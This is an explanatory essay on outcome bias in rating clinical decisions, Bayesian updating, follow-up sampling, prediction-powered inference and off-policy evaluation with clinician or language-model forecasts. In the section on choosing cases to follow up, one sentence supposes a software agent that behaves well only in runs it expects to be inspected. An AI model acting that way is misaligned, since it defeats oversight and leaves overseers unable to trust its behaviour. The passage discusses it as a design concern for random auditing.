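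In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 Dutch supervisors to score trainees' decisions in six invented cases. In one, a trainee gives antibiotics to a breathless patient, assuming pneumonia and never considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot. Across the six cases, identical decisions scored 6.26 on average after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, which is below the Dutch pass mark of 6.

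The trainee overlooked a serious diagnosis in both versions, so 5.25 is not necessarily the unfair score. The supervisors may have been too harsh on the unlucky trainee or too lenient with the lucky one. Their written comments wouldn't reveal the influence of the outcome, since 97% of their points were about the trainee's reasoning and actions, not the result.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch physicians descriptions of emergency care and asked whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been. They didn't tell one group the outcome, which helps show where the distortion comes from. The table gives percentages for three cases.

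| Case (intended quality of care) | Adequate, after bad outcome | Adequate, no outcome shown | Adequate, after good outcome | Risk, after bad outcome | Risk, no outcome shown | Risk, after good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44 | 84 | 88 | 32.4 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Trauma (below average) | 9 | 31 | 43 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 31.5 |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5 | 8 | 24 | 62.2 | 49.2 | 38.2 |

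A bad outcome made decent care look inadequate in the abdominal case. In the chest pain case, the care was meant to be poor, but the share of physicians who approved of it tripled when the outcome was good. A hospital that investigates only the cases that end badly will miss poor care like this. In a fourth case, about a headache, the care was excellent and the outcome made no difference to either answer.

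### How far one result should move a rater

Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. A rater who doesn't know the risks, or what the physician knew, has some reason to think less of a decision after it fails. Baron and Hershey agree that it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision if all we know is that a space shuttle exploded. They later criticised other research on judging by outcomes for failing to show that judging this way was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a logical fallacy, and that such judgments are worth studying whether or not they are biased.

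Bayes' rule shows how large the shift should be. Suppose a rater thinks that a decision was either careless or sound. After a failure,

new odds of careless = old odds × P(failure | careless) / P(failure | sound)

If careless decisions fail 16% of the time and sound ones 8%, a single failure doubles the odds that the decision was careless. A rater who thought there was a 20% chance of carelessness should raise that estimate to 33% after a failure, but lower it only to 18.6% after a success, because careless decisions usually succeed too.

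If the rater already knows what the physician knew and did, and what the risks were, the two probabilities are equal and the outcome should not affect the rating. People in the surgery experiments had this information, so by this standard their ratings should not have differed with the outcome at all. They may have doubted what they read, but they had no good reason to.

The physicians in Plaum's study had to estimate the risks themselves, so the outcome gave them some information. In the abdominal case, the share who called the care inadequate rose from 16% without an outcome to 56% after a bad one. If we treat these shares as one physician's probabilities, the odds rose by a factor of 6.7. Bayes' rule would justify that increase if inadequate care led to bad outcomes 6.7 times as often as adequate care and the physicians were unsure which kind the patient had received. But they had just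 read a description of the care, so the main thing they could learn from the outcome was how risky such care is.

One patient usually can't teach an experienced physician much about that. If a risk estimate rests on n similar patients, one more patient should change it to

(n × old estimate + 1) / (n + 1) after a bad outcome

n × old estimate / (n + 1) after a good outcome

The table starts from the 14.9% risk estimated by the physicians who saw no outcome.

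| Basis of the old estimate | New estimate after a bad outcome | New estimate after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 patients | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| 20 patients | 19.0% | 14.2% |
| 50 patients | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| Plaum's physicians | 32.4% | 20.0% |

These physicians had nearly 14 years of experience on average, but they reacted to a bad outcome as if they had seen only about four such patients before. The shifts correspond to about five earlier patients in the trauma case and three in the chest pain case. In the abdominal case, the estimate was higher even with the good outcome. No amount of earlier experience could justify that difference, but it is small enough to be chance.

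Baron and Hershey also devised a test in which Bayes' rule and outcome bias lead to opposite judgments. They asked students to imagine that a partner is choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that a red card wins each of them $20. One is an ordinary deck, which is half red, and the other is a mystery deck whose mix nobody knows. The partner first draws from the mystery deck, puts the card back and then switches to the ordinary deck.

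If every mix was equally likely at the start, a red card raises the mystery deck's chance of producing another from 1/2 to 2/3, so switching is a mistake. A black card lowers the chance to 1/3, so switching is right. The partner who loses has therefore chosen better than the one who wins. But after wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing, whereas after losses, three became more willing and 12 less. (About half didn't change their minds.)

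AI models make similar mistakes. Some software agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each with a choice of two tools. A log covered at least 180 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. One more failure would lower a 90% success rate over 200 runs only to 89.6%, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

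Nakayashiki had each model write a lesson about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson along with the full log and chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson raised this rate by about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by 18 points when it didn't. Some of the larger effect may be reasonable caution, since a recent failure could mean that a tool is broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no clear effect.

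AI judges can also be too lenient when a result is good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in an argument's steps and checks only whether the final answer is right.

### How many outcomes it takes

Luck averages out over enough cases, but "enough" can be a very large number. Suppose that a tool for clinicians would lower treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs

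n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

patients in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The trial would expect 216 failures in one group and 162 in the other, so more than 21,000 people would take part to reveal a difference of 54.

The Kenyan trial was less than half that size. Each of its clinicians saw about 94 patients, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Even a correlation of 0.01 between such patients would multiply the required number by 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, bringing it to nearly 21,000 per group.

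Ratings need far fewer cases because reviewers find faults much more often than patients come to harm. Suppose reviewers find a fault in 40% of care plans and the tool lowers this by a quarter, to 30%. The same formula then gives about 350 plans per group, roughly a thirtieth of the number needed to detect the same proportional fall in failures. But the smaller sample is useful only if the faults reviewers find are the ones that hurt patients.

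### Ways to limit the distortion

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't seem to work, according to earlier research cited by Van Sassen and colleagues. In their own study, supervisors gave the same scores again after stopping to write feedback. Instructions helped Nakayashiki's models more. The models chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time, instead of 11.6%, when the instructions for writing a lesson said to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. Giving the same instructions after both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%.

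Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, compared several remedies for outcome effects in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer houses fruit pickers beside a river and spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. Depending on the version, the river either stays low or floods after an unforeseen storm, killing a worker and two children. Compared with people who read that the river stayed low, those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and found the farmer more negligent and blameworthy.

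Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome did little, if anything, to stop it from influencing their later answers. The slight reduction in the effect could have been chance. The first estimate is still protected from the outcome, provided that the rater can't change it afterwards. An organisation can keep both ratings, using the first to judge the decision and the second to record what the outcome revealed, such as whether a television really had 8K resolution.

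The gap between ratings made before and after seeing the outcome measures how much the outcome changed the rater's mind. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes experiments that use this measure with participants who already know the probabilities, so the result is the only new information. When the risks are unknown, the gap reflects both bias and legitimate learning. Locking in the first rating also preserves any forecasting errors in it.

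Kneer and Skoczeń got the best results by having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. This seems to conflict with the surgery experiments, in which the outcome swayed people even though they knew the death rate was 8%. A stated risk probably corrects mainly hindsight bias and leaves some outcome bias behind. In the flood story, the outcome affected blame almost entirely by changing how likely a flood seemed, but about two-thirds of its effect on deserved punishment was direct. It is therefore safer to show raters only how often an action fails than to show them one result as well.

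Thinking about other possible outcomes also helped somewhat. When people read both endings of the flood story side by side, about 80% rated the two farmers' risks within five percentage points of each other. The effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49 standard deviations. Kneer and Skoczeń see this as evidence that the original shift was a bias, since most people stop rating the risks differently once they see that the farmers differ only in luck.

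A designer could try to get the same benefit by showing raters several simulated outcomes of one decision, though nobody in these experiments saw more than two endings. At a death rate of 8%, if each rater saw a separate set of five simulated operations, about 66% of raters would see no deaths and the rest would see at least one, so their judgments would still depend partly on luck. With fifty simulations each, more than 98% would see at least one death and the average would be four, but it would be simpler to tell raters the percentage.

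## Correcting many ratings with a few observed outcomes

A clinic that can't follow thousands of patients can still rate every care plan and phone a hundred of the patients afterwards. Those hundred outcomes show how far off the ratings tend to be, which lets the clinic correct the average rating of all its plans.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for predictions by machine learning systems, but it works for any rater. (Survey statisticians know the simplest version as the difference estimator.) The estimate is

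average rating of all the cases + average of (outcome − rating) in the followed-up cases

Suppose that reviewers give each of 1,000 care plans a probability that the patient will recover, and these ratings average 0.80. They also rate 100 other plans, picked at random, and the clinic phones those patients. Their ratings average 0.81, but only 69 of the 100 recover. The corrected estimate is

0.80 + (0.69 − 0.81) = 0.68

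If the differences between outcomes and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40 and the ratings themselves have one of 0.30, the standard error is

√(0.40²/100 + 0.30²/1,000) ≈ 0.041

Nearly all of this standard error comes from the 100 phone calls, which contribute 0.04 by themselves. If the clinic used only the 100 outcomes, the standard error would be 0.046. The correction removes a large bias, but the thousand ratings add only as much precision as about 27 more phone calls would.

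Ratings that had nothing to do with the outcomes would make the estimate worse, with a standard error of 0.056. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ:

λ × (average rating of all the cases) + average of (outcome − λ × rating)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic estimate, and setting λ = 0 uses only the outcomes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than that of the estimate from outcomes alone.

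The more strongly the ratings correlate with the outcomes, the more follow-up they can replace. If the correlation is r, then with the best λ and a very large number of rated cases, the clinic needs 1 − r² times as many outcomes as it would without ratings to get the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the phone calls, and 0.9 saves 81%. The clinic can't estimate r from the ratings alone, even if the raters are confident.

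### Conditions for the correction

The correction applies to averages. The clinic can't use it to predict which of the 1,000 patients will fail to recover, and subtracting 0.12 from every rating wouldn't change the ranking of the plans.

Raters must also rate the followed-up cases before they learn the outcomes. If hindsight lowered their average rating of those 100 plans from 0.81 to 0.72, the measured gap would shrink to 0.03 and the corrected estimate would be 0.77. A similar problem arises if the rater is a model trained on the same 100 cases, because it will fit them better than new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version of the method for this situation that makes better use of the data than setting some cases aside only for training.

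A clinic that compares two groups needs to measure the gap between ratings and outcomes in each. Suppose that 65% of patients recover whether or not the clinician has an AI tool, but reviewers rate plans made with the tool 0.80 instead of 0.70 because they like the fuller notes. If the clinic phones only patients treated without the tool, it will subtract 0.05 from both averages and still credit the tool with a 10-point benefit. Phoning 100 patients in each group would remove the false benefit, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.057, so the clinic could easily miss a modest real benefit.

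When the ratings are just "approve" or "reject", there is another way to correct them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures on a small labelled sample how often an AI judge approves good answers and how often it approves bad ones. Suppose a judge approves 80% of plans overall, 95% of those that work and 50% of those that fail. If x is the share that work, then

0.95x + 0.50(1 − x) = 0.80

and x is two-thirds. These rates can differ between kinds of cases, so rates measured mostly on colds could give the wrong answer for chest pain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by letting the judge's error rates vary between groups of cases.

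### Treatments that nobody tried

Following up patients shows only what happened under the treatment they received. A hospital considering a new dosing rule has records of how patients fared under the old one. Estimating the new rule's value from those records is called off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the old rule gives 20% of patients a high dose and the rest a low dose, while the new rule would give 80% the high dose. If 70% of patients do well on the high dose and 50% on the low dose, the new rule is worth

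0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

The hospital can estimate this by importance sampling, weighting each patient by the probability of their treatment under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. Each high-dose patient counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each low-dose patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The weighted average is correct in the long run, but it's noisy because it depends mostly on a fifth of the patients. If the old rule never used the high dose, there are no high-dose patients to weight.

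*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking clinicians to forecast how a patient would have done on a treatment the patient didn't get. No follow-up of that patient can check this forecast, called a counterfactual annotation, because the treatment was never given.

Adding the forecasts to the records as if they were extra patients gives wrong answers, even when every forecast is right. In an example from Tang and Wiens, half of all patients do well on any treatment and the other half do badly on any treatment, so every rule is worth 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, and a clinician correctly forecasts that the first would also have done well on the other treatment. Counting that forecast as a third patient makes two who do well and one who does badly, so the estimate rises to 2/3.

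Their solution is to let each patient count once and divide that weight between the real outcome and the forecasts. A patient who received treatment a contributes

w(a) ρ(a) r + Σ w(b) ρ(b) g(b)

Here r is the real outcome, g(b) is the forecast for an untried treatment b, and the weights w add up to 1. For each treatment, ρ is the probability that the new rule would choose it, divided by the weighted probability that the data contain either a real outcome or a forecast for it. If clinicians forecast every untried treatment and all the weights are equal, the contribution is simply

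π(a) r + Σ π(b) g(b)

where π is the probability that the new rule would give that treatment. A low-dose patient who did well, and who would have had a 70% chance on the high dose according to the clinician, contributes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76.

This estimate is unbiased if the forecasts are right on average for every kind of patient and treatment, and if every treatment the new rule might use appears in either the records or the forecasts.

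Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which patients receive several treatments in a row. They generated 50 sets of 1,000 simulated patients and estimated the value of new rules on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) and how often the estimates correctly showed whether a new rule was better than the old one.

| Use of forecasts | Typical error | Correct on which rule is better |
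|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Added as extra patients | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Reweighted, perfect forecasts | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Reweighted, forecasts assume the old rule afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| The same forecasts, adjusted for the new rule | 0.028 | 90.1% |

The last two rows concern an error about follow-up. When treatment has several steps, a clinician forecasting the outcome should assume that the new rule also guides the later steps, but is more likely to imagine the usual care. Tang and Wiens used the records to estimate the difference and adjusted the forecasts, which removed much of the error.

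Adding random noise to the forecasts did little harm. But all the forecasts came from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how well real clinicians can make them.

### Checking the forecasts against real outcomes

Errors in the same direction are more harmful than noise. If clinicians forecast that 80% of patients would do well on the high dose when the true figure is 70%, the equal-weight estimate for the new dosing rule becomes 0.72 instead of 0.66.

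Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, looked for a way to use flawed forecasts without this bias. They started from an existing method called doubly robust estimation, in which a model R̂ predicts the outcome for each patient and treatment. The estimate is the average over patients of

R̂(s, new rule) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a))

R̂(s, new rule) is the predicted outcome for patient s, averaged over the treatments the new rule might choose. R̂(s, a) is the predicted outcome for the treatment the patient received, and r is the actual outcome. ρ is the importance sampling weight. Like the correction for ratings, this estimate adds an average observed error to a prediction, but here the errors are weighted because the old rule chose treatments differently from the new one.

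Forecasts can be used in the prediction model, the correction, or both. Mandyam and colleagues proved that when the forecasts are wrong, only the version that uses them in the prediction model alone stays unbiased.

The dosing example shows why. If the model has learned from the clinicians that 80% do well on the high dose, it predicts 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 for the new rule. Of the real high-dose patients, 70% did well, which is 0.10 less than predicted. They make up 20% of patients and count four times each, so the correction is

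0.2 × 4 × (−0.10) = −0.08

and the estimate is 0.66, as it should be. In the other two versions, forecasts stand in for real outcomes in the correction, so the clinicians' optimism is partly checked against itself. With equal weights and every treatment forecast, both give 0.72, the same as Tang and Wiens's method.

The safer version has the stricter requirement that the old rule gave each treatment at least occasionally. If nobody ever received the high dose, the hospital has no real outcomes with which to correct the forecast, and the estimate stays at 0.74. Forecasts would be most useful for a completely new treatment, but the hospital would have to rely on them uncorrected.

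The hospital also has to know how likely each patient was to get each treatment under the old rule. If these probabilities are wrong, all three versions are biased. The probabilities could be wrong if physicians gave the high dose to patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested.

In simulations of sepsis treatment and of a phone app that encourages walking, biased forecasts affected the safer version least. Mandyam and colleagues also used hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. They treated the dosing of patients without kidney disease as the "old rule" and the dosing of patients with it as the "new rule". OpenAI's o1 model forecast the blood potassium that would have followed other doses. With 100 forecasts, the safer version had the smallest error of all the methods tested. Its error fell with more forecasts and then levelled off, while the other two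 versions' errors stayed high.

This test is more realistic than the simulations, but it isn't a clean comparison of two rules, because the researchers had to estimate the treatment probabilities and patients with kidney disease may respond differently to the same dose.

### How many forecasts to buy

Clinicians' time is expensive, so later work has relied more on language models. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) had five models forecast blood potassium and sodium after doses that patients hadn't received. When the records came from low-dose patients and the new rule used high doses, the forecasts reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. Women and men received nearly the same dosing, so using women's records to evaluate men's dosing gave an error close to zero without forecasts.

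The benefit levelled off after about 700 forecasts for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging two models' forecasts was no improvement on using the better model alone. This method leaves out the correction with real outcomes because the researchers didn't know the exact treatment probabilities, so a bias in the forecasts would carry over into the estimate.

Even with the correction, too many biased forecasts can make an estimate less precise. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out how many are worth buying for CANDOR's safer version. Suppose that the old rule gives a treatment with probability p, that there are m real outcomes for it with variance v, and that the forecasts are as noisy as real outcomes but too high or too low by e on average. Considering this treatment by itself, the best number of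 forecasts is

(1 − p) m v / (2e²m − (1 − p)v)

If the denominator is zero or negative, every extra forecast helps. For example, with p = 0.2, v = 0.21, five real outcomes and a bias of 0.1, the hospital should get as many forecasts as it can. If the bias is 0.2 instead, about four forecasts are best, and fifty are worse than none. With a hundred real outcomes, even a bias of 0.1 limits the useful number of forecasts to about nine.

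Xiang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that divides a budget among several sources of forecasts. Compared with using no forecasts, it reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinical problem and by 11% in a partly simulated problem about choosing exercises for students, which used forecasts from three real language models. These results are for a hospital or school that already knows each source's bias and noise. When the researchers estimated the bias and noise from small pilot samples instead, the reductions were 19% and 8%.

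*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to treatments with several steps and adds confidence intervals. It uses a model to simulate whole courses of treatment, then corrects the result with real ones. The importance sampling weights multiply from step to step, so a patient whose treatment was twice as likely under the new rule at each of ten steps would have a weight of 1,024. Capping the largest weights keeps the intervals from becoming enormous, but adds some bias.

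### Which cases to follow up

The correction works only if the followed-up cases are like the rest. Suppose the clinic phones only patients who came back with a complaint. Their plans have the usual average rating of 0.80, but just 40% of these patients recovered. The clinic would subtract 0.40 from its ratings and conclude that 40% of all its patients recover.

Choosing cases at random prevents this, whatever the reason some patients do worse than others. It also stops raters and agents from preparing for the check. A software agent that can tell which runs somebody will inspect could behave well only in those, so it's better to choose the runs at random after they finish.

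Random selection doesn't help if most of the chosen patients don't respond, as happened in the earlier Nairobi study, because those who do respond may be healthier or sicker than the others. Twenty calls to reach one hard-to-reach patient may therefore be more useful than twenty calls to new patients who answer immediately.

The clinic can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it knows those chances and weights the cases accordingly. Suppose that raters are unsure about 200 of the 1,000 plans, and that differences between outcomes and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 for those plans and 0.2 for the other 800. If the average gap is the same in both groups, 100 follow-up calls chosen with equal chances give a standard error of about 0.032. Splitting the calls into 43 for the plans raters are unsure about and 57 for the rest lowers it to 0.028. With equal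 chances, the clinic would need about 33 more calls to reach the same standard error.

More than half of those calls still go to patients whose raters were confident. If the clinic skipped those patients, it would never find out about notes that had misled every rater.

The driving robot asked only when an answer might change what it did next, and a clinic can use the same principle to decide when to stop following up cases. If it would keep a treatment at any recovery rate above 30%, it doesn't need a more precise estimate than 68%. But a small random sample is likely to miss rare disasters. If one plan in 500 causes a death, a clinic that follows up 100 plans has an 82% chance of finding no deaths.

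### Early substitutes for late outcomes

When each outcome takes a year to observe, people often measure something earlier. The potassium studies used blood levels a few hours after the dose. Those levels are a reasonable target for potassium treatment, but they don't show whether the patient went home healthy.

An early measure can even improve while the final outcome gets worse. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. A physician who judged the drugs by patients' heart rhythms would have approved them on the basis of real outcomes.

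The correction can't detect this kind of error because it treats the early measure as the truth. If 69% of patients feel better after two weeks but only 60% are well after a year, phoning more patients at two weeks brings the estimate closer to 69%.

A clinic can partly solve this by following a small random group for the full year and using the gap between their early and late results as a second correction. It has to measure that gap in patients receiving the treatment it is judging. Data from before the heart drugs wouldn't have shown what happens when a drug suppresses irregular beats, even though patients with fewer of them may well have lived longer.

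### What automated follow-up can save

Language models can make follow-up cheaper by doing some of the paperwork. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,046 recorded calls from a Chinese heart-imaging trial. Staff had phoned participants a year after they enrolled, and a typical call lasted about two and a half minutes. Software transcribed the recordings, and a small model trained for the task then classified whether the speaker was the participant and whether the participant had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. The model could answer yes, no, uncertain or not mentioned.

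The model agreed with experienced follow-up staff on 93.7% of these answers. On the calls from one hospital, it agreed with them 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for four radiology trainees who had each made about 30 such calls. It was weakest on hospital stays (82.7%), partly because people described check-ups in ways that sounded like admissions. Some other mistakes came from counting operations done before the trial, or from the speech software mishearing a word as "dead".

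Shi and colleagues calculated that if staff accepted the model's "no" answers and checked only its "yes" answers, they would have 57.2% fewer answers to review and miss about 2.6% of the events. They didn't try this in practice, and the calculation leaves out answers the model marked as uncertain or not mentioned. People still had to make the calls, so the reduction applies only to the work afterwards.

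A clinic could also use the first correction in this section by having a model classify every call and staff check a random sample. Staff would have to repeat the check because models change. When GPT-4 classified the same calls from one hospital at three times, its agreement with the experienced staff was 87.5%, 83.4%, and then 87.3%.

Checking a model against staff who listen to the same calls can't reveal that the caller asked the wrong question. The calls were meant to find out who had undergone invasive coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries through a thin tube. Callers asked about "surgery" because participants might not know the medical term. The model agreed with the experienced staff on 92.1% of the surgery answers, but its answers matched the trial's record-based verdicts on angiography only 53.2% of the time. The staff's answers matched those verdicts 56.4%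 of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the 31% of calls in which nobody mentioned surgery, but a better language model wouldn't fix that either.
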